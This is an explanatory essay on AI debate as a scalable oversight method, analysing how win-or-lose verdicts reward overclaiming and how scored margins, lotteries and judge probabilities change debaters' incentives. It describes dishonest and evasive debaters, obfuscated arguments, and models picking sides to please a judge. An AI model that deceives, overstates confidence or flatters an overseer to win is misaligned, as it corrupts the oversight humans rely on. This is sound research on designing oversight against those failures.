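# Does win-or-lose AI debate penalize calibrated uncertainty?

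## The debate game and what hedging means in it

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers human supervisors cannot check themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a less informed judge. The judge decides which did better, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them.

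Debate is proposed as a way to reward AI systems for work that a program cannot mark. A program can mark a numerical answer or run test cases on code, and Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count such automatic marking among the main causes of recent progress in AI. But no program marks a social science research project that way. An AI system could compute hundreds of subgroup statistics, pick the most surprising one and write it up well, and even an expert reader might not notice. Asking people to reward whatever looks good to them does not help much. In *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. Debate adds a second physicist, whose pay depends on exposing flaws in the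 first one's answers.

Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering increasingly difficult tasks. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognize when these are done well. In still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the judge to see, so a second system has to point them out. Its criticism may also have flaws, which the first system should be able to point out, and so on. In a debate, this exchange continues until it reaches something the judge can settle.

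### How the game runs

The simplest version has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
5. Each debater tries to maximize its own probability of winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues give the example "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

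"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer Alaska and Bali respectively. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, Bob wins. The debaters have left out almost everything one could say about the two places and followed a single line of argument to a point that the judge can assess. If both are strong players, their failure to find a better line is evidence that the arguments they left out would not have changed the result.

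If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii midway through the example debate, Irving and colleagues would have her lose, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. They admit that this would be an odd rule for a human conversation, in which people learn from each other, but they are concerned with fully trained debaters, who should have used their best arguments from the start. Even so, the rule penalizes a debater for changing its answer during the debate, so it should open with one it can defend throughout.

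Irving and colleagues point out that once the system has learned the debate game, it can give its opening answer and stop there. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that a single debate gives no particular reason to trust its result, and that the hope is that a model trained for long enough on winning ends up giving correct answers. So if winning depends on sounding certain, users may later receive certain-sounding answers and never see an opponent challenge them.

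The payoff in the fifth step makes the game *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, write this as u₂ = −u₁, where u₁ and u₂ are the two debaters' payoffs. No outcome can therefore reward both debaters for being honest. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both when both behave honestly, but decided against it. Nobody has a definition of honesty that training could apply in advance, so two debaters with a common interest could agree on consistent lies. A zero-sum game can still end in a tie, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) allows for ties on the grounds that two strong debaters will often agree if contradicting a true statement loses.

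An *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium) is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. In the vacation question, suppose the judge can always tell which of two destinations is better. If both debaters name the best destination, neither can improve its chances by switching, because any other destination would lose. This is therefore an equilibrium, and an honest one because both debaters give the true answer.

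Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They support this hope with an analogy to complexity theory, but they treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings but not others.

### Credence, calibration and two kinds of hedging

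The debaters described so far are honest or dishonest about an answer, but a debater can also be honest or dishonest about how sure it is.

A debater's *credence* in a claim is the probability it actually assigns to the claim, which may differ from the probability it states. Someone with a 70% credence in rain tomorrow would be equally willing to bet on rain or on drawing a red ball from an urn of 70 red balls and 30 white ones. *Calibration* is a property of stated probabilities and can only be judged over many of them. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance.

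Hedging means stating less than full confidence, and people do it for opposite reasons. In *calibrated hedging*, a debater states its actual credence, such as "I put this at 70%." This gives the listener information and lets a long enough record expose the speaker's errors. If only half of a speaker's 70% claims come true, the speaker is overconfident. In *evasive hedging*, a debater avoids any commitment that an opponent could attack. Debaters usually do this with vague words, but they can also do it with numbers. For example, an expert who believes 70% but says "fifty-fifty" to stay out of trouble is evading.

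Evasion was a problem in the OpenAI debates. Barnes and colleagues had people argue over physics puzzles about floating ice, and in one exchange the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of an iceberg varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but asked what "density varying" meant and raised a new question. Barnes described another case to Filan, in which a debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice at one point and the ice plus an air bubble inside it at another, whichever suited the argument. A judge is right to mark such moves down, but a judge who has learned to distrust every failure to commit may also mark down a debater who honestly reports 70% confidence.

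The 2018 paper makes some provision for calibrated hedging in arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. Ordinarily a debater can win by refuting one of its opponent's points, which would be unfair if the opponent offered that point only as weak support. Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often judge probabilistic arguments badly and that the idea needs experiments. The suggestion covers only the steps of an argument, and doesn't address how a judge should treat a debater whose answer to the whole question is a probability.

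### Three ways of being uncertain

"The debater is uncertain" can describe three different situations. Irving and colleagues remark that a debate about whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. This example helps distinguish the three situations.

*The debater does not know the answer.* This is like a coin that has landed but that the debater has not looked at. Someone with more information or computing power, perhaps the opponent, could find the answer. Sometimes neither debater can find it in practice. Barnes's example is RSA-2048, a very large number with two prime factors that are extremely hard to find. Any judge with a calculator program could check the factors, but a debater who cannot find them has nothing to show. An honest "I don't know" in this situation describes the debater's knowledge and tells the judge little about the question.

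*The debater knows the answer but cannot show it.* It has seen the coin, and the judge never will. Barnes gives the example of a model with a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. The model may have excellent grounds to trust the rule, but it no longer remembers the thousands of cases that would justify it. Her team had a similar problem in human debates with a question about slinkies, the toy springs. Videos showed beyond doubt how the slinky behaves, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation, so the team chose to avoid such questions. The same problem can arise with an opponent's argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning that both debaters know to be wrong, although neither can say with confidence which step contains the mistake. A debater in this position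 has a credence near 100%, so it misreports its belief if it hedges.

*Both debaters know only a probability.* The coin is under a cup that nobody will lift, and the best answer anyone can give is 50%. That probability reflects all the available evidence rather than laziness or weakness, and a debater who gives a definite answer claims more than anyone knows. Kovařík and Carey's basic model excludes this situation because both debaters see the true state of the world before they answer. They list debaters with partial information as a possible extension.

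Treating every admission of uncertainty the same way would therefore encourage some debaters to misstate their confidence. Rewarding all admissions would tempt a debater that knows the answer but cannot show that it is right to feign doubt, while punishing them all would push a debater that has only a probability to claim more certainty than it has.

A probability can't be calibrated if no fact settles the question. A critic who is "70% sure" that one poem is better than another, for example, may be reporting the strength of a preference. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that a question can have a right answer even when bias, missing expertise or limited time stops people from finding it, but it also expects some disagreements about good and bad to remain however long people reflect. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) deliberately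 uses subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have access to a true answer. Underspecified questions cause a similar problem by accident. While inventing arguments for the wrong side of some puzzles, Barnes and colleagues found that a reasonable reading supported a different answer.

### One author or two?

In a hypothetical debate, the question is whether the same person wrote two anonymous medieval texts. Ignoring collaborators and changes by scribes, the answer is either yes or no, but no document names an author and none is likely to turn up. An honest expert has compared the vocabulary, dialect and sources, and is 70% confident that one person wrote both. Her opponent has the same evidence and can't reach a better estimate.

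This makes the claim of common authorship *uncheckable*, meaning that it is true or false but no available judge can verify it, either directly or through evidence the debaters produce. The judge can check many smaller claims, such as whether a rare word occurs in both texts. Such checks eventually settle the vacation debate, but they don't settle this one. Nor can anyone test the expert's 70% on this pair of texts. One could test her on other pairs, whose authorship is on record but hidden from her, and see whether her 70% judgements are right about 70% of the time.

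Under the 2018 rules, an answer can be any sentence of moderate length, so she may open with "The same person wrote both" or with "There is a 70% chance that the same person wrote both". The instruction to reward the most useful true thing does not settle which answer should win. The flat answer would be more useful if it were true, but by her own estimate it has a 30% chance of being false. The hedged answer reports the evidence accurately, but a judge may find little use in it. Some later versions of the game do not allow the hedged answer. In the formal model in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a Responder tries to make the verdict go against the label a Proposer has picked, and the Proposer can pick only "same author" or "different authors", not a probability such as 70%.

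Whether the game penalizes an expert who says 70% depends on how the payoff treats a narrow preference, whether she chose her answer or the experimenter assigned it, how the judge interprets a stated probability, and whether "nobody knows" can be a winning answer.

The arguments that honesty wins may assume that some debater knows the answer. Barnes summarized the original theoretical claim to Filan as one about problems "where both the debaters know the answer". Lechner and colleagues likewise say the scalable oversight literature assumes a function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI.

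The early experiments also used questions that debaters could answer. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. The honest debater had the correct digit from the start. Barnes and colleagues looked for puzzles that debaters could reliably get right and that had one clearly correct answer. The two medieval texts would not have qualified, because neither debater has the answer and further thought would not supply it.

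## How a win-or-lose verdict rewards overclaiming, and how a scored margin avoids it

A debater can lose almost every debate because it states its credence honestly. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on the later OpenAI experiments, describes a claim with a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out true, the judge prefers the debater who was surer of it, so the honest debater wins only 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that training debaters to maximize their chance of winning will lead to dishonest behaviour.

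Small gaps in confidence, such as 98% against 99.99%, matter because long arguments produce them easily. Suppose an argument has fifty steps, exactly one step is false, and neither debater knows which. An honest debater should give each step a 98% chance of being true, while the debater defending the argument calls every step practically certain. If the judge checks one step at random, it holds up 49 times out of 50, and the defender looks better informed. In one argument tree that Barnes and Christiano drew up for a physics puzzle, the largest disagreement about any end point was roughly 100% against 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

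### The best report when only the ranking counts

The expert who is 70% confident that one person wrote both medieval texts has the same problem. Suppose for now that the claim can be checked. After she and her rival have each stated a probability, a record naming the authors is found in an archive. The judge gives the win to whoever put the higher probability on what the record shows, and tosses a coin if they stated the same probability. Her credence in "same author" is p, the probability she states for it is r, and the probability her rival states for it is s.

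- If r is above s, she wins when one person wrote both texts, which has probability p.
- If r is below s, she wins when different people wrote them, which has probability 1 − p.
- If r equals s, she wins half the time.

When her credence p is above one half, her best chance of winning is p, which she gets by stating a higher probability than her rival. Stating 100% does this against any rival who states less. If the rival also states 100%, she ties and wins half the time, while any lower report would win with probability 1 − p, which is less than half. So stating 100% *weakly dominates* every other report, meaning it does at least as well whatever the rival says and sometimes better. By the same reasoning, an expert whose credence is below one half should state 0%.

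With a credence of 70%, her chances of winning are:

| She states | Rival states 70% | Rival states 90% | Rival states 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 50% |

Stating her true credence lowers her chance of winning by 20 to 40 percentage points. Her rival has the same evidence and faces the same table, so both say 100% and each wins half the time. Each would also win half the time if both said 70%, but either could then raise their chance from 50% to 70% by saying 71%.

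Experts with credences of 51% and 99.9% would therefore give the same report, so a reader learns only which side of 50% the expert is on. A debater whose credence is exactly 50%, as for a fair coin, wins half the time whatever it says, so the payoff neither punishes nor rewards honesty.

The derivation treats the expert's credence as fixed, but she might learn from her rival's number. If he says 95%, he may have noticed a shared turn of phrase that she missed. That would usually raise her credence in "same author" and give her even more reason to say 100%. The advice could fail only if she took a high number from her rival as evidence against the claim.

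### Gambling when behind

A debater who expects to lose has a further reason to misstate its confidence. In the board game Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight that worsens their expected final score but raises their chance of an upset, because only the win counts. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to take similar risks under a win-or-lose verdict. They see a possible benefit, since a losing debater may search for a subtle argument that has some chance of proving important. But misleading the judge or lying can also increase the variance of the result.

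*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) solves a small game that quantifies such a gamble. One contestant knows the true probability of an event and the other knows nothing about it. In the example of the two texts, the expert knows there is a 70% chance that they share an author, while her rival has not read them and could honestly say only 50%. In equilibrium, the expert states 100% and the rival tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100%. If he said 50% instead, he would win only when the texts have different authors, which is 30% of the time. With the coin toss, he matches the expert half the time and wins half of those ties. The other half of the time he contradicts her and wins 30% of those contests, so his overall chance rises to 40%.

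### What forecasters do when only first place pays

Forecasting contests have the same payoff, and researchers have studied them for longer than AI debate. The usual contest scores each forecast with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the forecaster her highest expected score when she states her credence. A common one is the quadratic score, 1 − (r − x)², where r is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If someone simply paid the expert this score, and her credence was 70%, she would expect 0.79 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, so she would say 70%.

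A prize for the highest score removes the incentive to report honestly. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the forecaster at 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which is a 20% chance by her own estimate. She can raise that to 80% by reporting anything above 90%, because she then wins if the event happens. Choosing a different proper score would not help, because every proper score for a yes-or-no event ranks the report closer to the outcome higher.

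Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who receive a proper score but also want to beat someone. Such forecasters typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, so even a well-calibrated one looks overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler add that a decision maker who knows about the exaggeration can correct for it. For example, if forecasters care enough about the score to report 80% when they believe 70%, a reader can convert the 80% back to 70%. A reader can't do this when only winning counts, because forecasters then report 100% whether they believe 51% or 99%.

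Some contestants have acted on this incentive. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that the winner of a 2022 contest also tried to win rather than to make each answer as accurate as possible. The paper warns of a similar effect in rankings of AI forecasters. Many questions in a test may depend on one event, such as the 2024 US election. A model that treats one result as certain will do very well if that result occurs, so a model may rank first because it is overconfident.

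Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a contest's winner makes honesty strictly best for every forecaster. Suppose an expert and a rival each report a probability for one claim, and the rival's report is fixed. Each report the expert could make leads to one of four patterns: she wins whatever the truth is, only if the claim is true, only if it is false, or never. She has infinitely many probabilities to choose from, so many of them must share a pattern. Two reports with the same pattern give her the same chance of winning whatever she believes, so if one of them is honest, the contest gives her no reason to prefer it.

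Asking forecasters many questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem, though contest organizers have often hoped it would. In a counterexample from Monroe and colleagues, one forecaster knows that each of many independent events has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and say about 50%. If she reports 90% throughout, she beats a rival at 50% as long as more than 70% of the events go as she expects. If she reports 70%, she needs only 60% of them to do so. With 32 or more events, she does better reporting 70% than anything close to 90%, because the lower report protects her lead.

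A win-or-lose verdict rewards overclaiming on a single claim, but over many claims a debater who is far ahead can gain by hedging more than its evidence warrants. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants are approximately honest when each has a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's report or the outcomes well. Two copies of one model might come close to these conditions if they debate a moderate number of separate claims that someone later checks, but two experts with the same evidence and a single question do not.

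Adding contestants makes individual reports more extreme. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* that with enough forecasters, every forecaster in a pure or symmetric mixed equilibrium reports either 0% or 100%, even if they all hold the same belief. As the number of forecasters grows, the fraction reporting 100% approaches the probability they all believe. Ten experts who all believed 70% could reach an equilibrium in which seven report 100% and three report 0%, each with a one-in-ten chance of winning. A reader could recover the 70% from the fraction reporting 100%, although no expert stated it. Two debaters who both believed 70% would both report 100%, so a reader could not recover the 70% from their reports.

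### Right-or-wrong grading of language models

Scoring can reward overclaiming even without an opponent. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the confident falsehoods that language models produce to a similar scoring rule. Most tests of these models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". On such a test, the expert expects 0.7 points for answering "same author" and zero for admitting doubt. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

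They propose telling the model in advance how sure it should be to answer. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with credence p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty for a mistake is 1 point, and the 70% expert should answer because she expects to gain 0.4. At 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip), so she would expect to lose 0.2 by answering and should say that she doesn't know. Each test shows only whether her credence is above the threshold, but an examiner could narrow it down by varying the threshold.

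Training experiments suggest that models respond to such changes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B full marks both for correct answers and for openly expressing uncertainty. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in one trivia test, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it declined 27.5%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

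The reward in *Train for Truth* would be risky on its own. If "I don't know" gets the same reward as a correct answer, it is the best reply whenever the model has any doubt, and a model that fully exploited the reward would hardly answer anything. Qwen3-8B did not go that far and mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. But a flat reward for expressing doubt can encourage evasive hedging as well as calibrated hedging.

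### Paying the difference between scores

Barnes and Christiano propose to apply a proper scoring rule to the debaters' probabilities and train them to maximize their expected score instead of their chance of winning. The logarithmic score is one such rule. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to what turned out to be true, in units called nats. The 70% expert scores ln 0.7, or about −0.36, if one person wrote both texts and ln 0.3, or about −1.20, if not. To keep the game zero-sum, each debater receives its own score minus its rival's. This is the *scored margin*. The expert's payoff is

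- ln r − ln s if the claim is true,
- ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − s) if it is false.

Her rival receives the same amounts with the signs reversed, so the two payoffs always add up to zero.

She should still state her credence, p. If she states r, her expected payoff is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), minus her rival's expected score. If the two state their numbers at the same time, her choice of r cannot affect her rival's score, so she can ignore it. As r increases, the rest changes at the rate p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p, zero when r equals p and negative when r is above p. Her expected payoff is therefore highest only when she states p, whatever her rival states.

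Subtracting a competitor's score predates AI debate. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, subtracted the average score of all the other forecasters from each forecaster's score and showed that this could preserve the incentive to report honestly. With two forecasters, the result is the scored margin. Zero-sum competition is therefore compatible with calibrated hedging, and the overclaiming comes from the win-or-lose verdict.

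If an honest debater states her credence p and her rival states s, she expects a margin of p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when s equals p and positive otherwise, so by her own estimate she never loses on average. The table compares the payoffs to an honest debater, first at a credence of 98% and then at 70%.

| Honest report against rival's report | Chance of winning on ranking alone | Average margin, logarithmic score | Average margin, quadratic score |
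|---|---|---|---|
| 98% against 99.99% | 2% | +0.086 nats | +0.0004 |
| 70% against 99% | 30% | +0.78 nats | +0.084 |

The gains and losses behind these averages are very uneven. In the 98% example, the honest debater loses 0.02 nats each time the claim is true and gains 5.3 nats each time it is false. Over fifty such claims, there is a 36% chance that none is false and the honest debater only loses. The average gain reaches twice its standard error only after about 300 claims. Training on scored margins would reward honesty about nearly certain claims, but it would take many debates to distinguish that reward from chance.

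A logarithmic score also has no lower limit, so a debater who says 100% and is wrong loses an infinite amount, which no training procedure can use. Capping the margin would bring overclaiming back. Suppose that no debater can gain or lose more than one nat, and the rival says 99%. The 70% expert expects to gain 0.06 nats if she honestly says 70%, but 0.29 if she says 97.3%, because she still gains the full nat when the claim is false and loses almost nothing when it is true.

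The quadratic score needs no cap because it lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between two quadratic scores lies between −1 and 1. Irving and colleagues suggested the same range when they proposed that a judge award one debater a score a and the other −a, so that debaters would no longer benefit from a gamble that worsens their average result. The smaller range also shrinks the honest debater's advantage. As the table shows, the advantage at 98% against 99.99% falls to 0.0004, which even slight errors in judging could outweigh.

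A graded score can still reward debaters for misstating their confidence. Suppose the judge scores each debater by the probability she gave to the truth, minus the probability her rival gave. This margin is zero-sum and reflects how far apart the debaters were, but it rewards overclaiming. Before the subtraction, the 70% expert averages 0.58 if she says 70% and 0.70 if she says 100%. Dividing a fixed prize in proportion to the debaters' quadratic scores instead rewards underclaiming. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the debaters' total score differs between outcomes, which biases reports towards the less likely one. Against a rival who says 70%, an expert who believes 70% would do best to say about 62.5%. To avoid both problems, the judge has to use a proper score and subtract the rival's score from each debater's own.

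Witkowski and colleagues also found a way to keep a single winner by using a lottery, which they call ELF. Each of two forecasters starts with a 50% chance of the prize. ELF then adds half the difference between their quadratic scores to the higher scorer's chance and subtracts it from the other's. If the expert honestly says 70% and her rival says 99%, she wins 54% of the time, compared with 30% when the higher score always wins. A debater that maximizes its chance of winning this lottery also maximizes its expected score, so it states its credence. Under mild technical conditions, no other contest in which honesty is strictly the best strategy is more likely to pick the more accurate of two forecasters on a single event.

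This fits a remark by Irving and colleagues that noisy win-or-lose judgements can act as smooth scores. But the noise encourages honesty only if it follows the difference in a proper score, as it does in ELF, and a human judge's mistakes may not. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used ELF or a related randomized design. Contest organizers like a single large prize because it attracts publicity and saves on payments, but a training procedure can give every debater a numerical reward and doesn't need a single winner.

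Turn-taking can also remove the expert's reason to be honest. If she speaks first and her rival repeats her number, the margin is zero whatever she says. If both debaters argue before they commit to a number, she can gain by leading her rival to a worse estimate. Having both debaters state their numbers simultaneously, before they argue, removes both problems. Irving and colleagues also discuss simultaneous statements, but as a way to remove any advantage from speaking first or second.

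Separate probabilities can also mislead when claims depend on each other. Barnes and Christiano describe a dishonest debater whose case requires both A and B to be true. The honest debater knows that they can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If it gives each 50%, multiplying these probabilities gives a 25% chance that both are true. *Debate update* solves this by having debaters state later probabilities assuming the earlier answers were right. The honest debater can then give A 50%, and give B 0% if A is true.

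### When the judge's ruling takes the place of the outcome

All these rewards depend on someone finding out whether the claim is true. No archival record will settle the claim about the two medieval texts, so there is nothing to score the margin against. The debate's only result is the judge's ruling, which a training procedure could treat as the outcome.

The same proof then applies, but p is now the expert's credence that the judge will say one person wrote both texts, not her credence that one person did. If she expects the judge to say "same author" 90% of the time, her best report is 90%, and reporting 70% would lower her expected score by 0.12 nats. The scoring rule still rewards accurate forecasts, but of the judge's verdict rather than of authorship. Barnes and Christiano argue more generally that where nobody has the true answer, an incentive scheme is likely to reward whatever sounds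 plausible to human supervisors over what the model believes is best.

An unbiased judge can also cause overclaiming. Suppose a careful judge understands all the evidence, agrees that it supports "same author" at 70%, and rules for the likelier side. The judge will rule "same author" every time, so an expert who foresees this should state 100%, as she did when only the ranking counted. The margin rewards stating 70% only if the judge rules "same author" in 70% of such cases, for instance by drawing lots in proportion to the evidence.

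A debater, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence the event it forecasts, because that event is the judge's ruling. Under the scored margin, the debater who states the higher probability of "same author" gains if the judge rules that way, and the other gains if the judge rules "different authors". Once they have stated their numbers, each therefore has an incentive to argue for one side as if it were certain. If the expert thinks she is more persuasive than her opponent, she should raise her number at the start and then persuade the judge to rule "same author".

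The judge could instead give a probability. If the training procedure weights the two possible outcomes by the judge's final probability, the debater does best by reporting the probability she expects the judge to reach. The careful judge would arrive at 70%, so the expert would say 70% too. This improves on a yes-or-no ruling because the judge no longer has to round the evidence up to a certainty. But the expert is still predicting the judge's opinion, so she will be honest only as far as she expects that opinion to match her own.

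Other forecasters' answers can also stand in for the missing outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the trouble in contests to combining a single winner with noisy outcomes, since one yes or no reveals little about a 70% probability. They prove that, for a broad range of distributions, honest reporting can be an equilibrium even in a winner-take-all contest, provided that the contest scores forecasters against the underlying probability. Because nobody can observe that probability, their mechanism estimates it from the other forecasters' answers to the same question, and it learns how to weight those answers from other questions with known outcomes. In principle, this could yield a score for the authorship question too, but it would require a panel of independent experts and enough settled cases that resemble the unsettled one. With only two debaters, each one's target would depend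 only on its rival's number. Srinivasan and colleagues also say that the incentives in their practical mechanism are hard to analyse, so the proof covers only the ideal version.

Settled cases could help more directly if the debater cannot tell them apart from unsettled ones. Suppose the expert debates many pairs of texts, and for half of them the organizers have a record of who wrote them that she has not seen. If they score her against the record where they have one and against the judge's ruling elsewhere, her best report on a pair like this one is 80%, midway between 70% and 90%. If they score her only where they have a record, her best report is 70% throughout. That incentive disappears for any question she can tell nobody will ever settle.

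## What changes when each debater is assigned an answer

So far the expert on the two medieval texts has chosen her own answer. In most debate experiments, the experimenter would instead assign her to argue that one person wrote both texts, and her opponent to argue that different people did. She could no longer open with "70%", even though the evidence supports it, and admitting any doubt would help her opponent.

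In the 2018 design, by contrast, both debaters can pick the same answer. Irving and colleagues list this among their reasons for optimism, under the heading "No one is forced to lie". In a trial or a debating contest, someone has to argue the worse side and benefits from misleading the audience. Debaters who choose their own answers can agree on the true one and compete to explain it best, so training does not have to reward anyone for deception.

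The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues lets debaters choose their own answers in training. Assigned answers began as a way to test debate. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues made one debater honest and the other a liar. They recommend the same for experiments with people, who may tell the truth out of habit where a trained system would not. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play optimally should learn it.

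### The assigned design

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes an assigned-answer experiment at New York University that several later studies partly copied. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team, debated and judged questions about science fiction stories. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, which the experimenters randomly assigned to the two debaters. The debaters could read the whole story, which averaged almost 28,000 characters, but the judge could not. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew they came from the story, but a debater could still leave out the sentence that followed.

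The judge stated a probability for each answer on every turn and decided when to stop. Her score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she finally gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. This is a proper scoring rule with a small time penalty. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the debater's assigned answer, regardless of whether that answer was correct or what the debater believed.

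These scores do not make the game zero-sum. If the judge ends at 50–50, each debater scores −1, for a total of −2. If she ends at 90–10, the scores are −0.15 and −3.32, for a total of −3.47. A debater would rather leave the judge at 50% than take an even chance of leaving her at 10% or 90%, which averages −1.74. A debater who is behind gains by gambling under a win-or-lose verdict, but under these scores it gains by keeping the judge in doubt. It could do this by honestly pointing out that the evidence is thin, or by hedging evasively.

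Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of these debates. They were right 74% of the time in *consultancy*, where the judge questions a single expert who is assigned the wrong answer half the time. The experimenters assigned sides so that one debater would always argue for the correct answer, which let them measure whether judges could find it. They also picked questions on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed, so the debater on the wrong side usually knew it was wrong. Even so, the debaters rated about 10% of the questions as completely arguable. An honest debater might have answered "fifty-fifty" on those, but the experimenters never assigned that answer.

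### Letting debaters choose

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other has to argue for the opposite. They compared it with "open consultancy", in which one model argues for its preferred answer unopposed. The preferred answer was right on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of questions without an article and 71% of questions that included images.

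Judges noticed the model's wrong choices much more often in open debate than in open consultancy. When the model had chosen correctly, they did slightly worse in open debate, because the opponent then argued for a false answer. That tradeoff may be worth making in training, where a judge who accepts a model's mistakes reinforces them. But Kenton and colleagues found the model's choice by asking it each question directly. They then used debates with assigned answers and picked out the debater whose side matched that choice, so no debater chose an answer in order to win. They left to future work a version in which both debaters choose freely and may agree.

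*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports later experiments in which models chose which side to defend. The researchers first recorded four models' opinions on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145 of 300. They then told each model about a judge whose character clashed with its opinion, such as a vindictive judge for a model that put duty above retribution, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to pick the side the judge would like, so letting debaters choose removes the instruction to lie but still leaves them a motive to tell the judge what she already thinks. The models did this on questions where their own opinions were stable, so a debater with 70% credence in an answer may be even more willing to switch.

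The design in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to the original idea. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Both can win, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and a critic who thinks the solution is right does not have to invent an objection. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of debater and judge models on programming and visual logic puzzles. Compared with open consultancy, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. The researchers treat this condition as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

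The condition is hard to meet for the two medieval texts. A critic with the same evidence as the proposer can agree that one person probably wrote both, but the judge cannot test that agreement. The critic must also answer "agree" or "disagree", so the judge can't tell whether its credence is 70% or 99%.

### What a careful qualification can earn

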